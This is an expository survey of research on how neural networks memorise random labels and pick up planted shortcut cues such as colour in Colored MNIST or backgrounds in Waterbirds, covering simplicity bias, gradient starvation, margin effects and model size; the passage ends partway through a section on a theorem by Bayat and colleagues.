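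Both experiments compared a network trained on random labels with another trained on real ones. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) used random labels during ordinary training. They gave each ImageNet photograph a second label, drawn at random from 100,000, and added an extra output layer to predict it. Errors on the random labels changed only this layer, so the rest of the network trained on the true labels alone. By the end, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels. It failed to predict them when attached to an untrained network. Training on true labels had therefore produced features that identify individual photographs, but this does not prove that the network used those features to store the photographs' labels.

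In similar tests of ordinary training on CIFAR-100, dropout reduced the extra layer's accuracy, but so did weight decay and label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain labels). Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 and did not help on smaller subsets of ImageNet. They suggest that remembering individual examples is useful when a class has few of them, because a new image may resemble one.

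### Agreement on old images, disagreement on new ones

You can also watch whether separately trained networks give the same answers. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained three groups of 20 networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images: one with the true labels, one with random labels, and one with random pixels in place of the photographs. Within each group, the networks had the same design and data and differed only in their random starting parameters. Each network had three convolutional layers and trained for at most 100 epochs.

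After every epoch, Attri and Guth measured three things on both the training and test images. The cross-entropy shows how well the predictions fit the labels. The entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, shows how uncertain a prediction is, and is zero when the network puts all its probability on one label. The third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, shows how far the networks disagree:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

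If one network gives "cat" a probability of 1 and another gives "dog" a probability of 1, their average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If both networks give cat and dog equal probability, the average and the separate predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0. The measure therefore distinguishes conflicting predictions from shared uncertainty.

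With true labels, the networks disagreed little throughout training, on both training and test images. With random labels, their predictions diverged for a while as they memorised, then came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, their confidence and disagreement both kept rising while their accuracy stayed near chance. Confidence on a new image therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything relevant to it.

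Random pixels produced even stronger disagreement on new inputs, close to the level expected from 20 equally confident networks whose top labels were independent of each other. With photographs and random labels, disagreement stayed below that level, so the networks may have had something in common. Yet in further tests, networks trained from different starting points spread their labels for a given test image evenly over the classes.

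Networks that memorise their training images evidently label new images differently depending on their initial weights. These results count against a simple account of memorisation, in which every network gives a new image the label of the closest training image. If that were so, and the networks all measured closeness in the same way, they would agree on new images.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, had reached a similar conclusion, which they summed up as "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize". They compared four networks of three designs after training on CIFAR-10. They used an image generator to produce pictures that one network assigned as strongly as possible to a given class, then measured how far the other networks' predictions for those pictures differed. The differences were very small after training on true labels and large after training on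 random ones. When only some of the labels were random, the networks grew less alike as the share of random labels increased.

Gu and Tresp showed that the contrast holds across different designs, but they tested artificial pictures chosen to suit one of the networks. Attri and Guth followed the disagreement throughout training, using ordinary test images and more networks, but they tested only one design. "One way to learn" is too strong, since even the networks trained on true labels differed somewhat in how certain their predictions were.

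Experimenters can measure disagreement between networks without labelling the new images. But agreement does not show that the networks have learned the general rule, because two networks that both call every animal on grass a cow would also agree.

### How long memorising takes

Training on random labels often shows little visible progress at first. Gu and Tresp call this the hunting stage. Similar images with different labels push the parameters in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel. Once the network begins to fit the labels, it does so quickly, so a lack of early progress is not a reason to stop the run.

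One might expect the number of epochs to stay constant or rise as the dataset grows, because random labels have nothing in common that would make the next one easier. Attri and Guth found that it fell. They trained one network at each of five dataset sizes and recorded the epoch at which training accuracy reached 95%. The formula

t(n) = a + b/n

describes the results, where n is the number of training images. For random labels, a was 34.7 and b was near 75,000.

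| Training images | Epochs to reach 95% | Updates per epoch | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 34.7 + 24.0 = 58.7 | 29 | about 1,700 |
| 50,000 | 34.7 + 1.5 = 36.2 | 463 | about 16,800 |

With sixteen times as many images, the network needed to see each one about 22 fewer times, but it still processed far more images in total because each epoch was longer. Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of image presentations, 34.7n + 75,000. On this reading, each image needs about 35 presentations, and the run needs another 75,000, or about 700 updates, regardless of dataset size. A larger dataset spreads those 75,000 presentations over more images.

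Attri and Guth instead interpret the result as a sign that unrelated examples help one another. But b was almost the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, which fits a general start-up phase at least as well. When they kept the number of updates per epoch constant, the epoch count for random labels still fell. However, they also increased the step size in proportion to the dataset, so the network could still move about sixteen times as far per epoch on the full dataset as on the smallest. Neither version therefore rules out a start-up phase. Attri and Guth leave the mechanism open and offer the formula only as a description of their measurements.

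Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite in 2017. Their networks needed more epochs as the number of examples grew, and the increase was much steeper for noisy data than for real data. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Arpit and colleagues | Attri and Guth |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Plain, two layers of 4,096 units | Convolutional, three layers plus one dense layer |
| Noise | Random inputs in place of some images | Random labels, or random pixels in every image |
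| End point | 100% training accuracy | 95% training accuracy |

The kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Attri and Guth also saw the epoch count fall with random pixels when they kept the step size fixed. When they scaled the step size up, the networks failed to memorise the larger random-pixel datasets within 100 epochs. The choice of end point may matter more, because the time to reach 100% accuracy depends on the slowest example, and a larger dataset is likely to contain a slower one even if the typical example takes no longer.

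Capacity is another possible factor. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long small transformers, the type of network behind language models, took to fit random labels. They first estimated that these models could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. The time then depended on f, the share of this capacity that the labels would fill:

epochs ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.11 f)

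This gives about 15 epochs when the labels fill 2% of the capacity, 37 at 10% and over 1,000 at 40%. For a fixed model, more data means a larger f and slower memorisation. But when f is small, the curve is nearly flat, and start-up time could easily outweigh the effect of adding data.

Attri and Guth's network had several million parameters. If the same storage estimate applied to it, random labels for all 50,000 images would fill only a few per cent of its capacity, so their result need not conflict with Song and Ye's. But capacity does not explain the 2017 result, because that network had about 20 million parameters and even more spare capacity. Finding out which difference matters would require varying the network, the noise and the end point one at a time.

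### What a network still learns from random labels

Random labels contain no information about the images, but a network trained on them can still learn structure from the images themselves. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) showed this for the first layer in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* Small patches of a photograph vary in characteristic ways, for example from light to dark across the patch. The principal components of the patches are the directions in which they vary most, ranked by the amount of variation. After training on random labels, the first layer's weights vary along these same directions.

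Maennel and colleagues used a symmetry argument to prove this alignment for inputs with a bell-shaped distribution and starting weights that favour no direction. Random labels don't favour a direction either, so the only special directions are those of the data. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed approximately the same alignment for real images, with both real and random labels. Tidy-looking first-layer filters are therefore not evidence that a network has learned the classes.

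The alignment can speed up later training. The experimenters trained a network on 20,000 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images. In some set-ups it learned the second set faster than a new network did, whether the new labels were real or random. They scaled the weights back to their original size before the second round, so larger weights alone do not explain the speed-up. In a small network, starting with first-layer filters drawn at random with the same statistics as the trained ones gave almost the whole benefit.

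With other settings, training first on random labels slowed later learning. Units in the later layers had become so specialised that many stopped responding to new images. The effect was weaker in wider networks.

Data augmentation changes what happens when a network fits random labels. It shows the network altered versions of each image, such as crops, mirror images and colour changes, all with the same label. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained networks on random labels with and without augmentation. To test the features a network had learned, they classified each new image by the true labels of the 20 training images whose features were most similar. The results below are for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

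| Training | Accuracy using the network's features |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels | 83.6% |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3% |

When the network memorised random labels without augmentation, its features lost even the modest usefulness they had before training. With augmentation, it still memorised every random label, but its features became nearly as good as those learned from true labels without augmentation. It memorised the labels in its last few layers, where accuracy on the true classes collapsed. The earlier layers contained almost no information about the random labels. The loss and the features took about 3,000 epochs to start improving.

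Anagnostidis and colleagues propose that the explanation is again capacity. Augmentation produces so many distinct images that the network cannot store each one separately. It has to recognise different versions of a photograph as the same photograph, and features that do this also tend to group similar objects. To test this explanation, they gave every altered version its own random label, so that recognising the photograph no longer helped. As the number of versions grew, the network could no longer fit the labels in the time allowed.

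In another test, the experimenters took 1,000 images and, instead of altering each one, used 50 different photographs of the same class as its versions, all with one shared random label. The features were no better than without augmentation, at 12.4%, while ordinary crops and colour changes of 1,000 images gave 54.7%. The useful information came from seeing the same photograph in several forms, which is why Maennel and colleagues had left augmentation out of their own experiments.

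## How to plant a misleading cue, and which cue a network picks

Planting a cue, unlike shuffling every label, leaves the general rule in place, so the network can rely on either the rule or the cue. The experimenter picks a cue, sets how often it agrees with the label, and decides what cue, if any, the remaining examples carry. The experimenter then builds test sets in which the cue helps, does nothing or misleads.

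Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, planted a simple misleading cue in MNIST. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then added a 3-by-3-pixel patch to the corner of 95% of the training images in the first class and 5% of those in the second. A network can sort these images by the shape of the digit or by the patch.

### Three test sets

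Take two classes of equal size and a cue strength of 95%. The experimenter makes three versions of the held-back images:

- matched, where the cue agrees with the label in 95% of images, as in training
- randomised, where a coin flip decides which cue each image gets
- reversed, where every image carries the cue of the wrong class

| Model | Matched | Randomised | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the cue | 95% | 50% | 0% |
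| Uses only a perfect core feature | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right on 99% of images where the cue agrees with the label, and on 41% where it disagrees | 96.1% | 70% | 41% |

The last row is closer to what real networks do. If a is the accuracy on images where the cue agrees with the label and b the accuracy where it disagrees, the scores are

matched = 0.95a + 0.05b, randomised = (a + b)/2, reversed = b

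The matched score depends little on b, and would fall by only five points if b fell from 100% to zero. The randomised score is ambiguous on its own, because a network that ignores the cue could also score 70%. Comparing a with b shows whether the network relies on the cue.

Many published "reversed" tests are only partly reversed. If the cue still matches the label in 10% of test images, a model that uses only the cue scores 10%, not zero.

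### What the remaining examples carry

A reported cue strength of 95% can mean two things. If the other 5% of examples carry the wrong cue, the cue agrees with the label in 95% of the data. If they carry a random cue and there are two classes, half of them agree by chance, and the true agreement is 0.95 + 0.05/2 = 97.5%. In a training set of 10,000 images, that leaves 250 exceptions instead of 500. With C classes and C cues, the true agreement is ρ + (1 − ρ)/C, where ρ is the share of examples deliberately given the right cue. The same ambiguity arises in label shuffling when the random draw can return the true label.

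Some papers report how often a cue is randomised, and others report how often it agrees with the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes one of its features as having 10% noise. The feature's value is random for a tenth of the examples, but half of those still fall on the correct side by chance, so the feature is 95% predictive. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) reports the true agreement, because it paired each of ten shapes with its own colour and gave the images that broke the pairing one of the nine wrong colours. Its scale starts at 0.1, where colour and shape are unrelated. A strength of 0.5 is a strong cue with ten colours but a useless one with two, where chance agreement is already 0.5.

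Experimenters can also plant a cue by selecting which images to keep, rather than editing each image to suit its label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a scheme that colours each digit at random, then keeps it with a probability of 90% if the colour matches the label and 10% if it does not. Out of 1,000 digits, about 500 match and 500 do not, and the scheme keeps about 450 of the first group and 50 of the second. This gives a cue strength of 90% but discards half the data. The same method would work for photographs, where choosing which pictures to include is easier than repainting their backgrounds.

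### Colored MNIST

The best-known planted cue is the colour in Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built. They gave digits from 0 to 4 the label 0 and the rest the label 1, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%. They coloured each digit red or green according to the resulting label, but reversed the colour in 20% of cases in one training set, 10% in another, and 90% in the test set.

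| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network, ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network, ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Network, invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Hypothetical model using colour only | 85% | 10% |
| Hypothetical model using digit shape perfectly | 75% | 75% |

(The 85% assumes training sets of equal size. The other figures in the table come from Arjovsky and colleagues, apart from the 10%, which follows from the design.)

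The label flips make colour a better predictor than shape, so that colour is right for 85% of the training images and shape for 75%. A perfect learner with access to both would use colour whenever the two disagreed, and would score 85% on those images. The 17.1% therefore does not prove that networks irrationally prefer colour to shape. The network scored slightly more than 85% on the training images, so it must also have fitted some individual examples.

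Colored MNIST therefore tests whether a training *method* can avoid a cue that helps in training. Arjovsky and colleagues designed it for their own method, invariant risk minimisation, which treats a feature as unreliable if its link with the label varies between training sets. The method looked very successful on this test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) made colour the reliable feature and the digit the unreliable one, and the method's failures were clearest in that version. Swapping the roles is a useful control in any cue experiment because it shows how much a result depends on the particular features.

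The name now covers several datasets. In Lim and colleagues' version, the colour cue is 95% reliable and no labels are flipped, so digit shape predicts the label perfectly. A network that relies on colour there is using the less predictive feature, which is a more interesting finding than reliance on the most predictive one.

### A simple feature beside a complex one

Shah and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the harder feature is just as good as the easy one, or better. They measured how easy a feature is by counting the straight pieces in the simplest decision boundary that classifies as accurately as the feature allows. If positive examples lie on one side of a point and negative ones on the other, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in k separate bands, or slabs, the boundary needs k − 1 pieces.

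They also made an image version by stacking pictures. One class had a handwritten 0 above a CIFAR-10 automobile, and the other had a 1 above a truck, so each half predicted the label. A network trained on only the vehicles told them apart with 95.4% accuracy, so a network could learn the vehicle cue.

To find out which half a trained network used, they randomised one half at a time. Replacing the digits with random ones scrambled the network's outputs, while replacing the vehicles had essentially no effect, even on the network's confidence. All four network designs they tried behaved this way. Randomising each feature in turn gives stronger evidence than the three test sets above, which vary only the cue and so cannot show that a network ignores the core feature altogether.

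In this image experiment the digit always matched the label in the training data, so a network could ignore the vehicles without making training errors. Shah and colleagues changed this by using the noisy feature mentioned earlier, which was simple but only 95% predictive, alongside 49 seven-slab features that each predicted the label perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on new data and 50% when the simple feature was randomised. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%, so there was enough data to do better. The networks trained with it had a training accuracy between 98% and 100%, so they had fitted most of the examples where the simple feature was wrong, but in some way that did not carry over to new examples.

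Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a general version for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the features are independent within each class, and a straight boundary on one of them separates the classes by a wide enough gap. Then, under some technical conditions, including that training converges, the trained network depends on that feature alone, however many complex ones there are. They found a weaker form of this effect with ordinary photographs. When they combined a small part of the information in one image with the rest from another, the network's prediction still followed the small part. A separate network could classify the images well using only the information the first ignored.

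### How well a cue predicts, and how easily a network learns it

Which feature a network uses depends on how reliably the feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues call these properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023).

Hermann and Lampinen had varied both. Their inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy feature, which a single layer can compute. The second half contained a hard feature based on XOR, which checks whether two values differ and requires more than one layer. They kept the hard feature's agreement with the label at 90% of examples and varied the easy feature's from 50% to 100%. When the easy feature was barely predictive, the network used the hard one. By the time the easy feature's agreement reached 80%, the network relied more on it,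 although the hard feature was still right more often.

Their image experiments used ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. When two of these features predicted the label perfectly, the trained network represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. They measured this by decoding, which means training a simple linear classifier to recover a feature from the network's internal activations. Untrained networks showed the same ranking. An experimenter can therefore roughly predict which cue a network will favour by decoding each one from an untrained network, which takes very little compute.

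The ranking does not hold in general, because how easily a network learns a cue depends on the network and on how the cue appears in the images. Networks trained on ImageNet, for example, tend to classify by texture rather than shape, the opposite of what happened with these drawings.

Hermann and colleagues changed ease directly. They generated data from a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut, then made the shortcut's values larger. Since the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have used the shortcut a little, so they measured shortcut bias as

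bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier

where reliance is how closely the predictions follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the core feature. It runs from −1 to 1. Deeper networks had a larger bias, and purely linear ones had little.

They repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours were the two features. When both colours predicted the label equally well, the network's bias towards the circle's colour grew as the circle became larger relative to the square. The network could also rely more on the larger circle's colour when it predicted the label less well than the square's. This may help explain why networks often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

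| Experiment | Easier feature is right | Harder feature is right | What the network relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, slabs | 95% | 100% | Only the easier feature |
| Hermann and Lampinen, strings | 80% | 90% | Mostly the easier feature |
| Hermann and Lampinen, strings | about 50% | 90% | The harder feature |
| Hermann and colleagues, shortcut values 64 times as large | 85% | 90% | The easier feature, more than an ideal classifier would |

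There is no general rule for how much ease makes up for a given loss of reliability. The table shows only that a network can pick a much easier cue over one that is five or ten points more reliable.

Lim and colleagues proposed measures that also work on real images. Label each image +1 or −1 by its true class (y) and again by the cue it carries (g). The predictability of the cue is the average of y × g, which is 0.9 for a cue strength of 95%. Its availability is

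A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

Here K is the neural tangent kernel, a table of how far a training step on one image shifts the network's output for another. Availability is high when a step on one image shifts the outputs for other images with the same cue in the same direction. In their patched digits, availability rose as the patch grew from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels. On real photographs, shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. This does not show that the measure can identify a shortcut in advance, because they had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's predictions.

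Decoding can also mislead, because a feature can dominate a network's activations without being the only one the network uses. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output an easy and a hard feature separately. The networks were perfectly accurate on both for new inputs, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their internal activations. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Decoding can help identify a cue that may be a problem, but a randomised test is needed to confirm that the network relies on it.

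### Why ease can outweigh reliability

Researchers have offered three main explanations. The first is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple functions. It fits the results of Shah and colleagues well, but it describes what happens more than it explains how. It also doesn't explain why a network, even if it learns the simple feature first, doesn't learn the better one afterwards. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise this question in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*.

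*Gradient starvation* is one answer. Suppose the grass alone brings the probability of "cow" up to 0.99. The gap between prediction and label, which sets how hard a photograph pushes on the parameters, has then shrunk from 0.5 to 0.01, so this photograph contributes a fiftieth as much to learning about the animal. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition, in which feature 1 starves feature 2 if

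dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Here s₁ is the strength of feature 1 in the data and z₂* is the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. Making one feature stronger makes the network respond less to the other.

In a small example, the points of two classes form interlocking curves, and a network learns a curved boundary between them. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow straight gap between the classes. The network then learns a nearly straight boundary that does not depend on the vertical position, even though this boundary passes very close to the data. Longer training, dropout and weight decay did not restore the curved boundary.

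The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs by adding (λ/2)‖ŷ‖² to the loss, where ŷ is the network's raw outputs. This prevents the network from becoming so confident about an example it gets right that the example stops contributing to training. On Colored MNIST, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, although the experimenters chose the settings using the test set, as was usual for this task. When they erased the digits and left only the reversed colours, the networks with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. The penalty had made the network less certain about colour, which allowed the digit to outweigh it.

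Starvation explains why the examples that agree with the cue stop teaching the network anything. It does not explain what happens to the exceptions, which the cue gets wrong and which therefore keep pushing. Puli and colleagues address these with *the preference for large margins*. With labels of +1 and −1, the margin of an example is y·f(x), the network's output counted as positive when it has the right sign. Cross-entropy is then

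log(1 + exp(−y·f(x)))

which keeps falling as the margin grows. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier moves towards the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights.

One experiment trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number was the label itself, a perfect core feature. Another was a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 were noise. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the cue agreed with the label and about 30% when it did not.

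The classifier favours the cue because it can fit the training examples with smaller weights that way. Getting a margin of 1 from the core feature takes a weight of 1, which squared is 1. The cue is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 is enough, which squared is 0.01. This leaves the exceptions with a margin of −1, which the classifier has to raise by 2 using their noise. With k exceptions and d noise values per example, that adds about 4k/d to the sum of squared weights. For 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise values, the sum is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, a twentieth of what the core feature requires. This estimate ignores chance similarities between noise patterns, which increase the sum. Puli and colleagues proved that the cue still outweighs the core feature if the cue is large enough, fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, and there are many noise values for each exception. The classifier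 does not need more parameters than training examples.

Their remedy is a loss that rises again once a margin gets too large, which pushes all margins towards the same value. In their linear task, which has fewer input values than examples, only the core feature can produce equal margins. On a task of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender is the misleading cue, the remedy raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to between 79% and 83%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the baseline varied a lot between them.

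### Where the explanations differ

We cannot conclude that an explanation is right just because a remedy based on it works. Spectral decoupling, for example, came out of the theory of gradient starvation, but it also limits margins, and Puli and colleagues count it as one of their own methods.

The task with 298 noise values is a better test because the cue and the core feature are both linear. Each needs one straight boundary, so they are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' count. That count predicts no preference, but the classifier preferred the cue. Puli and colleagues also point out that this task violates an assumption in the formal theory of gradient starvation, even though spectral decoupling works on it.

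In the setting of Morwani and colleagues' proof, at least, simplicity bias is a consequence of the preference for large margins. The margin here is the network's output measured against the size of its weights, and the classifier with the largest possible margin uses the linear feature alone. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer uses a linear feature even when the gap between the classes is much wider along a slab feature. Their result need not contradict the margin explanation, because that gap is a distance between inputs, and a wider gap does not always give a larger margin.

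Changing the loss separates the explanations further. Squared error, (y − f(x))², is smallest when every margin is exactly 1, so it gives no reward for larger ones. If large margins were the whole story, training on squared error should remove the preference for the cue. Lim and colleagues showed in 2026 that it need not. They analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the cue. For clusters that lie in unrelated directions, the weight on the direction of cluster k is, apart from its sign,

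w = πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the share of examples in the cluster, m its distance from the origin and σ² the spread within clusters, taken as equal for all of them. Suppose m = 1, a large cluster holds 45% of the data and a small one 5%. If σ² = 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the large cluster counts for about six times as much. If σ² = 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.98, and the imbalance hardly matters.

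Adding spectral decoupling to squared error did not move the decision boundary. Adding strong spectral decoupling to cross-entropy moved the boundary to the same place as squared error, where the cue still had an advantage. Experiments with a small nonlinear network on four clusters gave consistent results.

This is consistent with the proof that equal margins lead to the core feature, because that proof covers a noiseless core feature, which a classifier can match exactly. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, every direction is noisy and no linear classifier can give all examples the same margin. Margin control should therefore help most when the core feature is clean, but real images seldom have one.

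The size of the training steps and batches also affects which cue a network picks, which none of the three explanations predicts in its basic form. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, networks trained on a two-class Colored MNIST learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches, which make each training step more random, reduced the shortcut bias. In the paper's theoretical analysis, training on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut and training on small batches favours the core feature, but the analysis assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features. Puli and colleagues similarly found that changing the learning rate and weight decay moved worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing.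 Comparisons between two cues should therefore hold these settings fixed, since any difference may otherwise come from the settings.

Random variation in the inputs has the opposite effect. In the same Colored MNIST experiments, adding noise to the images strengthened the shortcut bias, although the noise carried no information about the class. Noise probably also explains why linear models showed little bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments but a severe bias in Puli and colleagues'. Hermann and colleagues generated each input from the two features alone, so the classifier had no unique details by which to memorise exceptions to the cue. Puli and colleagues gave each example 298 random numbers of its own, so the classifier could follow the cue and memorise the exceptions separately.

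## What happens when a shortcut and memorised exceptions combine

Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs of cows and camels, 9,500 with the expected background and 500 exceptions. A network that has so far learned to use only the background classifies 9,500 of them correctly. Its average loss is lowest, at about 0.20, when it assigns 95% probability to the label that usually goes with the background. The 500 exceptions are 5% of the data but account for about three quarters of this loss.

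The network can remove the remaining loss by learning to recognise the animal, which works for every photograph. It can also keep using the background and memorise the 500 exceptions from features specific to each one. Either way, training accuracy reaches 100% and the loss approaches zero. The gradient shrinks along with the loss, so once the network has memorised the exceptions, little gradient is left to train it to recognise the animal.

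The stored exceptions do not help with new photographs, so accuracy on a randomised-cue test stays near 50% while training accuracy rises from 95% to 100%. Puli and colleagues' linear classifier, described above, came fairly close to this extreme, since its scores with the right and the wrong cue average about 60%.

### Waterbirds, and why larger models can do worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how this depends on model size. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, the celebrity photographs mentioned earlier, where gender is the cue. The other used Waterbirds, now a standard dataset for such experiments. Its makers cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto forest or open-water backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and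 all other species as landbirds.

The 4,795 training images include 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so about 5% are exceptions. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Some of the labels are wrong, as LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) note in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*.

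Sagawa and colleagues trained models of many sizes on both tasks. For CelebA, they widened a convolutional network. For Waterbirds, they ran the images through a fixed, pre-trained network, computed up to 10,000 random features from its output, and trained a linear classifier on those. They also upweighted the exceptions, so that each of the four groups contributed equally to the loss.

| Task | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models large enough to fit every training example |
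|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average accuracy rose with model size on both tasks. The small models in the table made mistakes on the training exceptions, so they had not been able to memorise them all. The large models made no mistakes on the training exceptions but many on new ones.

This result applies to upweighted training. Without upweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, at over 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds.

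To find out which properties of the data matter, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 artificial examples, each with 100 noisy copies of the label and 100 noisy copies of a cue. Size did harm here too, raising worst-group error from 28.5% to about 55%. When they replaced the cue with pure noise, the harm disappeared. Two properties controlled it:

- *Group proportions.* The larger the share of examples that agreed with the cue, the more the large models suffered. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better than small ones.
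- *The signal-to-noise ratio of the cue.* They divided the variance of the noise in the core feature by the variance of the noise in the cue. Large models did worse than small ones only when this ratio was high enough, and never when it was below 1.

One explanation is that large models tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. Suppose the core feature is the label, +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise pushes the feature to the wrong side of zero in about 16% of cases, so a model using it has to memorise about 1,600 of 10,000 examples. If a nearly noiseless cue matches the label in all but 500 examples, a model using that cue has to memorise only those 500.

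They proved a version of this for linear classifiers with many noise features. Memorising an example takes extra weight, and ordinary training ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. This sum need only grow with the number of exceptions if the classifier uses the cue, but it grows with the size of the whole dataset if the classifier uses the core feature. The proof guarantees a worst-group error of at least two thirds, but only under extreme conditions. At most one example in 2,001 can be an exception, and there must be at least 100 exceptions, which implies more than 200,000 examples.

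### Why removing data worked better than upweighting

Upweighting multiplies the loss of each exception, for example by 19 if there are 19 ordinary examples for each one. This matters as long as the model makes mistakes. A linear classifier that can fit every example ends at the smallest weights that give each one a margin of at least 1, and this requirement doesn't depend on how much each example's loss is multiplied. Upweighting therefore changes how the classifier reaches its final solution but not the solution itself.

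Subsampling discards ordinary examples at random until all groups are the same size. In the example above, it would leave 500 ordinary examples and 500 exceptions. A model using the cue would still have to store 500 examples, while one using the core feature would store only about 160, so using the core feature now takes less memorisation. On CelebA, a large model trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted model. Average error was about 11% for both. Sagawa and colleagues also found that strong weight decay helped large upweighted models by stopping them from fitting every training example.

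Later work has narrowed the claim about size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained networks of several designs without upweighting. Larger networks did no worse than smaller ones on the worst group, and larger pre-trained networks did better on Waterbirds. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), a theoretical paper, found that increasing model size generally helps or does no harm in a regression setting, and proved that subsampling the majority helps.

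LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pre-trained models generally improved worst-group accuracy, but only when the classes were suitably balanced. They balanced classes rather than groups because group labels are often unavailable. On CelebA, upweighting the smaller class worked at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued, as one would expect if the weights stop mattering once the model fits all the training data.

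Cutting the larger class down to the size of the smaller one lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but raised it on CelebA. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, so equalising the classes also discards most of the 184 landbirds on water. On CelebA, the rare group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so equalising the classes kept all of them and raised their share of the data.

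### A theorem about example-specific features

In the explanation of Sagawa and colleagues, models prefer the cue because it is less noisy than the core feature. Bayat and colleagues removed this advantage and asked what the ability to memorise does by itself. Each of their examples has a label y and a cue a, both +1 or −1, and the input is

x = (core feature, γa, ε)

The core feature equals y, apart from a little noise. The factor γ = 5 makes the cue larger than the core feature, so the classifier learns the cue faster. The last part, ε, is d random numbers with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each example and independent of y and a. The cue agrees with the label with probability ρ = 0.9 in training and 0.5 in testing.

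The published paper and the preprint both describe the scaling in two inconsistent ways. The input contains γ times the cue, but the formula for the data gives this product an average of a, which would cancel the factor of 5. The proof contains terms in γ², which fit only the first description. It also takes the core feature to be exactly y, with no noise.

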